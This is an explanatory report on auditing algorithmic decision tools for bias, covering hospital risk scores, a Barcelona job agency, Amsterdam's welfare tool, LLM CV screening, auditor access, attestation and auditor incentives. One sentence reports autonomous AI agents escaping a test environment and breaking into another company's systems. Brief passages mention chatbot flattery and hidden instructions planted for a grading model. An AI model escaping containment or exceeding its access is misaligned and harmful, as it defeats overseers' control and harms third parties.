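The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They linked the scores to diagnoses, test results and insurance claims. They used the race that patients had reported to the hospital. Anyone who identified as Black counted as Black, and the White group excluded anyone who had also reported another race or ethnicity.

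The software predicted the cost of a patient's care, and by that measure it looked fair. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. At the median score, care cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with the patients' health. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

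Cost was a poor substitute for need because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other likely barriers to care, such as transport, competing demands from work or children, and worse relationships with doctors.

To estimate the size of the bias, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally healthy. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No retrained model achieved this increase, although it is often quoted as the effect of fixing the software. When the researchers trained new models, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the model that predicted cost and 26.7%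 in the model that predicted active chronic conditions. But the chronic-conditions model was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had enrolled people at random among those with similar scores.

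The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined cost with health. Among patients with the same score, the new target reduced the excess illness of Black patients by 84%. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study of the same problem, needed only 1,024 patients to identify the least biased target in a similar dataset.

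Such an audit needs a second measure to compare with the tool's own target. Hospitals have blood tests and diagnoses, but an auditor of the supermarket chain's tool might have only managers' ratings of the people they hired, and those ratings could be biased too.

### A Barcelona employment agency, stage by stage

Bias can also enter before or after the software does its work. Galdón-Clavell examined this at Barcelona Activa, a city agency that matches jobseekers with employers. The data covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022. The process had seven stages:

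1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to one of its analysts.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.
5. TalentClue returns matching profiles.
6. The analyst chooses a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and makes the final decision.

Overall, the process looked fair to women, who made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The pattern looked different in the shortlisting rates for particular kinds of job.

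| Type of job | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.44% | 9.53% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 9.45% | 7.43% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 8.12% | 6.74% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 11.74% | 12.12% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 11.87% | 9.00% | 0.76 |

The gap was also wide among people aged 46 to 55, where analysts shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women. The vacancies for which women's profiles were put forward had a minimum salary that was on average €1,147 lower than those for men's profiles, and there was a gap in 15 of 20 sectors.

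The overall figures don't quite support Galdón-Clavell's argument that an audit of the model's output alone would have passed the system, because they already include the choices of analysts and employers. Pooling very different jobs obscured the disparities in those figures. The change between the search results and the shortlist is better evidence for looking beyond the software. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the matched candidates but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. A test of TalentClue's results alone would have missed that drop.

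Testing the software alone would also reveal little about how analysts used it. TalentClue let them filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency kept no record of which filters they used or whom the searches left out. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labour force but did not appear in the data, so an auditor could not calculate a selection rate for them. They might never have registered, or somebody might have removed them when preparing the dataset.

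These findings don't prove discrimination. The data contained no information about skills or work experience, and the gender of many candidates was missing. The same person could also appear in many pairings, so standard significance tests overstate how certain the results are. Some groups were very small. Analysts shortlisted 3.5% of non-binary candidates, compared with 11.9% of men, but only 285 records belonged to non-binary people.

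Between 2017 and 2022, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3. But the overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18% to 9%, and a lower rate limits how large the gap can be, so the change may not mean that the agency became fairer. An audit of only one of those years would have given a poor idea of the others.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check before and during live use

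Amsterdam tested a welfare tool carefully before launch, but the results differed in live use. The city built Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, which its caseworkers had been doing. The tool considered 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefit claims, but not gender, nationality or age. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

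The city chose to compare the share of each group's applicants that the tool wrongly flagged, because a needless investigation can involve home visits and delay payments. It ran the tool on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff rechecked the cases without consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

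The tool could look biased in the other direction under a different measure. When it flagged a Dutch applicant, it was wrong 39.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for other applicants.

To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among cases that had not deserved investigation, it did the reverse. After retraining, the tool wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate. The Dutch government's algorithm register listed the city's bias analysis among the advantages of the upcoming pilot.

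In 2023 the city ran almost 1,600 new applications through the corrected tool. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. It also led to more investigations, though the city had wanted fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The city stopped the pilot that November.

Nobody has fully explained the change. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. Lighthouse Reports thinks this may explain why the tool flagged too many people, but not why the bias reversed. Chance may have contributed. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the tool wrongly flagged 15% of the men, close to its earlier rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 18% of the women. Chance alone would produce a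 gap that large about 8% of the time. The reversal is a good reason to keep measuring a tool after launch, but weaker evidence that this one was biased against women.

An audit can find bias only against the groups it compares, so the city also missed a bias against full-time parents, whom it had not checked. Lighthouse Reports found that the tool was more likely to wrongly flag them, and that the correction for nationality had widened this gap.

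Amsterdam also took the unusual step of measuring bias in its caseworkers' decisions. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. A deployer that doesn't measure its staff can't tell whether a biased tool is better or worse than the people it replaces. When the pilot ended, the city returned to the caseworkers' process.

### Language models that screen applicants

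Large language models are well suited to paired tests, because auditors can submit thousands of applications without wasting a recruiter's time. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to invite fictional candidates to a phone interview for real US jobs. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or White. Each job advertisement had four pairs, so the researchers also ran tests that grouped the pairs by advertisement.

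OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured White names. It advanced only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear preference. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after correction for the number of models tested. Most of the newer models also favoured women. The largest gap was 5.8 points, in a model that advanced only about a quarter of candidates, so men's impact ratio was roughly 0.8.

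Gao and colleagues suggest that AI companies changed how they train models to behave, but they did not test this explanation. The contrast between old and new models also depends on a single model from 2023. Each model received the same short instruction and a simple profile, whereas real screening tools may give it much more to read. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic context to such tests, in a 2025 study cited by Keita and colleagues, simple instructions to avoid bias failed and the models favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points.

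The result can also depend on what the auditor asks the model to do. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills in every version. They asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary, recommend jobs and write a short assessment for each. All five models' salary estimates were on average higher for the male versions, by 1% to 2.8%.

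GPT-4o-mini, one of the five, gave the male versions an average of $899 more. In the interview test by Gao and colleagues, the same model favoured women by 1.85 percentage points. An employer that used it for both tasks could favour women when choosing candidates and men when setting pay.

The two studies used different signals, which may explain part of the contrast. Gao and colleagues changed only the name. Keita and colleagues also changed titles, pronouns and descriptions, so that a man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". To separate these effects, Keita and colleagues ran a further test on 300 CVs with four of the models. When the descriptions were the same, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of the four models when they were instructed to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they were instructed to act as a senior HR expert.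 The male descriptions raised the estimate in every case. A small change to the instructions can therefore alter the measured bias, and in a real hiring tool the vendor or the employer may have written those instructions.

### Tracing bias through several suppliers

A vendor that builds its product on another company's language model may change the product's bias by upgrading to a newer version of the model. In tests by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's models favoured White names in 2023, slightly favoured Black names in 2024, and showed no clear preference in 2026. If the supermarket chain's vendor had followed those upgrades, the direction of bias could have changed twice without the chain altering anything, and an audit of one version would have been of little use in predicting the bias of the next.

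Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) argue in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that each part of a hiring system can pass its own test while the whole system discriminates. They reviewed research and laws but took no new measurements, so they don't show how often this happens. It could happen with the tool that rewards unbroken employment. Suppose one company supplies software that extracts dates from CVs equally accurately for men and women, another supplies software that gives identical records the same score, and the chain applies one cut-off to everybody. All three could truthfully report that they treat men and women alike, yet women would pass far less often.

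An auditor could look for the source by processing the same applications repeatedly and changing one part of the system each time. Removing the 20 points would make the pass rates equal, which implicates the scoring rule. But those points matter only because so many applicants score within 20 points of the cut-off, which the chain chose. Both companies therefore contributed to the disparity, and either could reduce it. The test also requires access to all the parts at once, and Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that there may be no single company that has them all.

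They recommend logging the software version, settings and cut-off behind each decision, and any manual changes by staff. An auditor could then check whether a disparity appeared after an update, after the employer changed a setting or when different people began to apply. Barcelona Activa had no record of its analysts' keywords or filters, and TalentClue did not reveal how its search worked. Galdón-Clavell could therefore measure the disparities in shortlisting but not how much the platform and the analysts had each contributed.

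## What an auditor must be able to see and verify

In Barcelona, missing records limited what the audit could conclude, and most auditors face a similar problem. Their findings depend on what the vendor and the deployer let them see. Auditors also need to confirm that the system they examined is the one making the real decisions.

### Levels of access

In the earlier example, the supermarket chain's hiring tool adds 20 points for applicants without a long employment gap, and 52% of men pass compared with 36% of women. The chain and its vendor could give an auditor five kinds of access to the tool.

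| Access | What the auditor could find | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published results only | The women's impact ratio of 0.69, if the chain published both pass rates | Whether the figures are correct, and why fewer women pass |
| Black-box access | That a long gap costs an applicant 20 points, and whether a woman's name changes the score | How many real applicants have gaps, and what recruiters do with the scores |
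| Decision records | The disparity at each stage and warehouse, and its link with employment gaps | Whether the gap itself lowered the scores or something that goes with it |
| Model internals | The exact scoring rule, including parts that rarely matter | How the rule affects real applicants, and why the vendor chose it |
| Documents and staff | Why the vendor rewards unbroken employment, and whether anyone checked that it predicts good work | Whether the tool behaves as the documents and staff describe |

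More technical access doesn't always help an auditor find the disparity. An auditor who read the whole scoring rule would see the 20 points, but would need the applicants' records to learn that long gaps are not equally common among men and women. If they were, the same rule would produce no disparity. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), outside researchers often have only black-box access, while a company's own staff may see everything inside the model. But staff can miss problems that appear only in real use.

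An auditor can sometimes establish a disparity from group totals alone. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated software that the tax administration used to detect fraud in childcare allowances. The institute could not query the model and had only counts of past decisions and their accuracy for each group. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) reports that the institute's analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

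Zaccour and colleagues also simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other public health insurance coverage. They tested *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to published figures so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. With 1,000 records and a moderate amount of noise, the totals were very unlikely to mislead an auditor. That amount typically changes each count by two or three people. If it changed the hiring tool's passes from 520 men and 360 women to 523 and 357, the impact ratio would be 0.68 instead of 0.69. The same noise would be too much for a single warehouse where 8 of 20 men and 6 of 20 women passed, because adding two to the count of women who passed would raise the ratio from 0.75 to 1.

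Individual records let an auditor look for causes, but incomplete records can be more misleading than good totals. In the simulations, results became unreliable with fewer than about 1,000 records. When the auditor ran the model on records missing an important input, large disparities looked smaller than they were. *Synthetic data*, artificial records that imitate real ones, gave the worst results. All four methods of generating it understated the disparities, and one made the models look fair however biased they were. A chain that gave an auditor synthetic applicants could therefore appear cooperative while hiding the problem, perhaps unknowingly.

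Documents can reveal a questionable choice before anyone measures its effects. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give the example of Facebook's News Feed, which around 2017 weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes when ranking posts. The company's data scientists later found that posts provoking angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned this from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the ranking objective might have made Facebook justify it earlier. But Cen and Alur warn that models built from the same data, or by the same procedure, can behave differently, so an auditor still has to test the finished product.

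### The case against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than submit inputs and see outputs. It says they should also have *white-box* access, which is full access to a model's internals, and *outside-the-box* access, which covers information such as documentation, training data and internal test results.

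Their first reason is that a system can receive too many different inputs for anyone to try them all, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. This is how the paired test missed the 20 points. Black-box access also prevents auditors from studying a system's parts separately, which makes a fault harder to trace and fix.

Casper and colleagues add that an auditor can find a fault by querying a system, but can't rule one out that way. Their example is a chatbot that may flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If a classifier could not tell from the model's internal activity whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be good evidence that the model was not adjusting its answers to match the user's politics. An auditor could use the same method to look for traces of applicants' sex inside a CV-screening model. The auditor would probably find some, because names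 and work histories carry that information, but finding them would not prove that they affected the scores.

Cen and Alur instead recommend black-box access as the minimum. It lets auditors test the actual model and use the same procedure on many products, and it reveals few trade secrets. Cen and Alur accept that it can't show what the developers intended and that some audits need more access. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, though a company could use the argument for a minimum to refuse any further access.

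Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much it helps an auditor to see a model's internals. They trained 1,650 small classifiers with varying gaps between two groups' average predictions. Another neural network, acting as the auditor, estimated each gap from the classifier's answers to between 4 and 100 queries. Increasing the number of queries or the auditor's computing capacity improved the estimates more than letting it see more of the classifier's internals. In a separate test, where the auditor had to detect whether reported answers were the model's real ones, access to internals was decisive.

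The first result partly follows from the measure. A gap in average predictions is a property of a model's outputs, so seeing more outputs helps. The classifiers also had only five inputs, far fewer than a language model has when it reads a CV. But the result fits what auditors have found in practice. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the bias in the health software without studying its internal calculations.

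Much of Casper and colleagues' evidence concerns rare failures, such as an unusual input that defeats a chatbot's safeguards. Systematic bias recurs in ordinary decisions, so a large enough set of records will usually reveal it if the auditor compares the right groups. Their argument for documents applies better to bias audits, because Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the disparity only by knowing that the software predicted cost. For the hiring tool, an auditor should probably ask for decision records and documents first, then black-box access to test suspected causes. Internals become more important if those tests can't explain a disparity or the auditor doubts that the answers are genuine.

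### Legal and practical barriers for outsiders

Auditors in other fields normally have a right to see confidential information. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audit systems in areas such as finance, food and nursing homes, and found that all of them had some way of providing this access. Outside auditors of AI usually depend on the company's consent for access. When HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit, the auditor reviewed the documentation for just one assessment and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models.

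Even a serious incident may not give outsiders more access. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three researchers conducted the only external investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

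Researchers who test a system without permission risk legal trouble. Many websites prohibit fake accounts in their terms of service, and for years it was unclear whether breaking those terms was also a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Computer scientists Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove wanted to create fictitious job seekers and vacancies on hiring sites to see whether race, gender or age affected how the sites ranked candidates. In 2016 they and Christian Sandvig, who had helped to classify algorithm audits into five kinds, challenged the law.

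In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that merely violating a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It therefore dismissed the case without deciding whether the Constitution protected the plaintiffs' research. The ACLU of DC, which represented the plaintiffs, calls this a victory on its case page but cautions that it was "just one judge's opinion".

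Companies can also sue researchers for breach of contract. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) says that courts pointed out this option even as they narrowed the computer crime law. Researchers can argue that the terms did not bind them or that the company lost almost nothing, but they may have to pay a lawyer to do so. Raji and colleagues report that Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying its advertising, and that Instagram threatened legal action against the German organisation AlgorithmWatch, which then ended its investigation.

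Trade secrecy is a legitimate concern for some kinds of access. A vendor's training procedure may be its most valuable property, and competitors can sometimes work out features of a model from its answers alone. The California Consumer Privacy Act's section on risk assessments does not require businesses to divulge trade secrets. But secrecy is a poor reason to withhold a hiring tool's pass rates for men and women, which reveal very little about how to build the tool.

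Privacy law is harder to reconcile with auditing. European data protection law requires organisations to share only necessary personal data, but an auditor of the hiring tool needs each applicant's sex, score and result, and perhaps ethnicity, which is particularly sensitive.

Outsiders who are refused access to a system can sometimes test a replica instead. Zaccour and colleagues describe how the French non-profit La Quadrature du Net investigated the family allowance fund's fraud detection software in 2023. The group knew what the model was designed to predict but couldn't query it and had no suitable records, so it built a replica and tested that on invented profiles. Such a replica can show that a design is likely to disadvantage certain people, but the fund can always reply that the real model behaves differently.

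### Safer ways to give access

The simplest reform would be a *safe harbour*, a law that protects researchers from prosecution and lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. Raji and colleagues include legal immunity among the protections that an audit system can give auditors. The conditions could resemble the precautions Wilson and Mislove had planned. Researchers would have to limit the load on the websites' servers and state in every fictitious profile and vacancy that it was not real. A safe harbour would help researchers test public websites, but would not give them access to a tool that only the supermarket chain's recruiters can use.

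For more sensitive material, Casper and colleagues recommend secure rooms on the company's premises, where auditors can study a model without taking a copy away. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors to nuclear sites, and financial auditors handle confidential accounts under contracts and professional rules. Auditors could also work remotely through an interface that lets them run analyses on the model but not download it. Alternatively, the company could give auditors a mock model and mock data for developing their tests, then run those tests on the real model and data. Confidentiality agreements should cover code and personal records but leave auditors free to publish their findings about bias.

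Companies could also disclose information in tiers. The chain might publish group totals with a little noise added, give approved auditors the individual records, and show the model's internals only in secure rooms. EU rules already give approved researchers access to data from the largest online platforms. Zaccour and colleagues think noisy totals should be public by default but should not replace access to individual records.

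Readers need to know how much access the auditor had, because an audit of published figures and an audit of the whole decision system could both report "no bias found". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), on companies with the most advanced models, proposes grading audits by their level of assurance. A bias audit could at least list what the auditor requested and what the company refused.

### Confirming which system made the decisions

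A company could present an auditor with a system that does not represent the one it uses on real people. Cen and Alur say that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the auditor has the right system.

Inspectors in other fields have long faced a similar problem. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals, which patients rated as cleaner during inspection periods. Another study found that unannounced inspections of nursing homes gave better information about the quality of care.

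As a basic safeguard, the vendor can identify each version of the model by its *hash*, a short string calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it. If the audited and installed models have the same hash, the two files are almost certainly identical. But a matching hash doesn't show that the installed model produced a particular applicant's score, or that the chain still uses the same cut-off.

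Logs can connect the model to individual decisions. If the chain keeps the detailed logs that Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend, along with the applications, an auditor can take a random sample and rescore it with the audited version. If 1% of the recorded scores did not match that version, a sample of 300 would include at least one mismatch about 95% of the time. A *tamper-evident* log also shows whether anyone has changed or deleted an entry. It doesn't show decisions that nobody entered, so the auditor should compare the log with another source, such as the number of confirmation emails sent to applicants.

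The auditor can also submit the same test applications every few months without warning. Different scores would show that something in the system had changed, but matching scores would not rule out a change that affects other applications. Language models may score the same application differently each time, so the auditor would have to run each test repeatedly to tell an update from ordinary variation.

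*Remote attestation* provides stronger evidence by having a computer chip vouch for the software it runs. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes it for public agencies that use a language model to help assess research proposals. Applicants should not see the scoring rubric, in case they write for the model instead of describing good research, but they need some assurance that the agency followed it. The procedure would work as follows:

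1. The agency publishes hashes of the approved model, rubric and instructions.
2. It records the hash of each proposal as submitted. It then converts the proposal to plain text, checks it for hidden instructions to the model and logs anything suspicious.
3. A protected area of the processor loads the model and rubric, calculates their hashes and signs them with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An outside verifier compares them with the published hashes.
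4. The model assesses the proposal inside the protected area, which signs the result together with the hashes and the time.
5. The signed record goes into a tamper-evident log, where an appeals body can check it.

If everything works, the record shows that the approved model and rubric processed the recorded text and that nobody altered the assessment afterwards. The assessment could still be unfair, and Bicakci says explicitly that a biased model or a badly designed rubric would pass every check. The guarantee also depends on the chip's manufacturer, and the conversion to plain text may miss some hidden instructions. An agency that maintains its own list of approved versions has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci would prefer an independent body to hold it. Applicants also can't challenge a criterion they are not allowed to see.

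For the hiring tool, this procedure would prove that the approved rule scored a woman's application and did not give her the 20 points. It would not show what the recruiter did next. In Bicakci's design, a human panel also makes the final funding decision, and its members separately record any disagreement with the model.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that tests a model inside a protected area and publishes the result with the model's hash. Later users receive evidence that their answers came from the tested version. The prototype ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. The researchers expect newer hardware to reduce the extra cost to perhaps five times the normal price. They also had to compress the model, which lowered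 its accuracy on a general knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. An auditor could not assume that a compressed model had the same bias as the original.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a vendor followed its own rule, rely on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes how a bank could prove that its credit scores came from an approved model without revealing the model. The auditor would still need other evidence that the inputs were genuine and that the bank had deployed the model properly. Bicakci considers such proofs too computationally demanding for the large language models that might assess grants.

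Zero-knowledge proofs are more practical for simpler calculations. *ZK-SR117* (2026) used 32 proofs to verify the gap between two groups' approval rates across 32,768 real US mortgage applications. Each proof took less than four seconds, and the combined result was within 0.3 percentage points of the true gap. The design also includes a way to choose the applications at random, so that a bank can't select a flattering sample. But the proofs don't check whether the bank's records are accurate. If the bank had recorded applicants' groups incorrectly, the calculated gap could be wrong even though the proofs were valid.

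## Who carries out the audit and who pays

An auditor has to check that a company's records are accurate, and the findings may depend on who chose and pays the auditor. Four kinds of auditor examine decision systems: the company's own staff, firms it hires, outsiders such as journalists and researchers, and state inspectors.

| Auditor | Usual access | Incentives | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
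| Internal team | Code, records, documents and colleagues | Protecting the company from scandal, but also keeping their jobs | Nothing that managers won't support |
| Firm that the company hires | Whatever the contract allows | Winning the next contract | Nothing, though it can refuse to sign a favourable report |
| Journalists and researchers | Public websites, leaks and data from volunteers | Publishing something new or striking | Nothing directly, though they can embarrass the company |
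| State inspectors | Whatever the law lets them demand | A legal duty, but also budget limits and political pressure | Records, and sometimes changes or fines |

Auditors often speak of first-, second- and third-party audits, but people use these labels inconsistently. Some call a consultant's audit "third-party" even if the vendor paid for it. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues point out that such an audit may differ little from an internal one if the vendor also sets its scope and little has to be done about the findings.

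### Internal teams

Internal auditors can examine a tool before it has rejected anybody. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out a framework for such audits. All but one of them worked at Google. The auditors compare a product with the company's own AI principles in five stages, which at the hiring tool's vendor might go as follows:

1. *Scoping.* The auditors read the product plan and confirm which principles apply. They write an ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of its social impact, with help from outside experts and people from groups that might lose out.
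2. *Mapping.* They record who is responsible for each part of the tool and interview the engineers. They also start a list of ways the tool could fail and how much harm each failure would do, a technique from safety engineering.
3. *Artifact collection.* They gather the documents they need, including a *datasheet* on where the training data came from and a *model card* on what the model is for and how well it works for different groups. If a document is missing, they may make the product team write it.
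4. *Testing.* They try inputs that seem likely to make the tool fail, such as CVs with long career breaks, and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. *Reflection.* They compare the results with the principles, agree a plan of repairs with the engineers and write a report. They may recommend abandoning the product.

Internal auditors could catch problems that an outsider would miss. For example, an engineer might mention in an interview that the tool adds 20 points for unbroken employment, and the auditors could ask whether anyone had checked that this predicts good work. The framework also produces documents that outside auditors can use later.

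But it doesn't settle how large a gap between groups is acceptable. According to the framework, engineers will want a threshold, and the field could develop one, as safety engineers have done for physical risks. The vendor's team also examines the tool before launch, so it can't measure how the supermarket chain's recruiters will use the scores.

Internal auditors also share an interest with the company they examine. The framework acknowledges this and warns against audits that become "acts of reputation management". *Outsider Oversight* recounts how Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to its product plans. Timnit Gebru, who left in that dispute, had helped to write the framework. Google said that she had resigned. A company can reduce the pressure on its auditors by separating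 them from the people who build or use the model, as guidance for US banks suggests. But managers still decide whether to act on the findings, and the public can't check the findings unless the company publishes the evidence.

### Hired auditors and audit-washing

A hired auditor can bring expertise that the company lacks and may find it easier than an employee to deliver bad news, but the company still controls the contract. When HireVue commissioned the narrow audit described earlier, it set the scope and handled public communication of the results. Anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Another vendor, pymetrics, helped its auditors decide which questions to ask, an arrangement the auditors called a "cooperative audit".

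Neither case proves that the auditors were lenient with the company, but there is good evidence from other fields that paying clients influence results. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. Selling other services to the same client can add to the problem. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron, and many people think the firm's fear of losing them contributed to Enron's overstating its profits by $1.5 billion.

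Requiring companies to change auditors regularly is only a partial solution, because the new auditor lacks the old one's knowledge of the client's business. A new auditor of a hiring tool might be less friendly with the vendor but take weeks to understand its data.

*AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, German Marshall Fund, 2022) warns of *audit-washing*, the use of an inadequate audit to make a questionable practice look acceptable. A company can do this with standards so vague that it can hardly fail. When US regulators settle privacy cases, they often require the company to obtain an outside assessment, but the assessor checks it against the company's own goals. One such assessment of Google suggested perfect compliance, even though several courts had ruled against Google's services in the same period.

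A company can also get a favorable result by choosing a convenient scope for the audit. The face recognition company Clearview AI advertised that its software was 100% accurate for all demographic groups, according to a test method that the ACLU had used. Even if that was true, the test did not cover how Clearview had collected its photographs, which was the subject of lawsuits in several places. Similarly, an audit could show that a video-interview tool gives men and women equal scores without testing whether the scores are relevant to the job.

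Goodman and Trehu recommend that rules requiring an audit specify who carries it out, what they examine, why and by what standard. This would make empty claims easier to spot. The statement "an independent audit found no bias" is only a partial answer to the first question, because readers can't tell who paid the auditor. But a company could answer all four questions honestly and still hire an auditor it expected to be lenient. To find out whether auditors are more truthful when the company they audit doesn't hire them, researchers need to compare auditors who work under different arrangements.

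### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studies environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor to measure their air and water pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 at the textile factories that made up most of the sample. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

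The experiment covered 473 factories and ran for two years. About half continued to hire their own auditors. For the others, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
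- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Towards the end, they also repeated readings at some of the factories that had hired their own auditors, which let them compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

| Finding | Factory hired the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
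| Readings for airborne particles that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Readings in the same range when others repeated them | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. The researchers concluded that auditors had invented many of the readings in this range because a result slightly under the limit would attract little attention. If factories had been aiming for the limit, the repeated readings would have clustered there too, but they did not.

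Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the researchers had assigned them, so the change did not come from recruiting more honest people.

Factories also polluted less once the reports were more accurate. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary) lower in the group with assigned auditors. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from their research network, reports a 28% fall for air and water pollutants, which sounds more definite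 than the paper's own results.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 points, which could easily have been chance. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because they had the most to fear from the regulator. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%.

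The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the experiment had no separate control group to test this. The researchers argue that higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, since auditors could have taken the money and continued to invent readings. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits.

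Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, with software choosing the auditors and factories paying a fixed price. 3ie, which funded the study, adds in *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms* that experts recheck the auditors' work.

### How far the result applies to software

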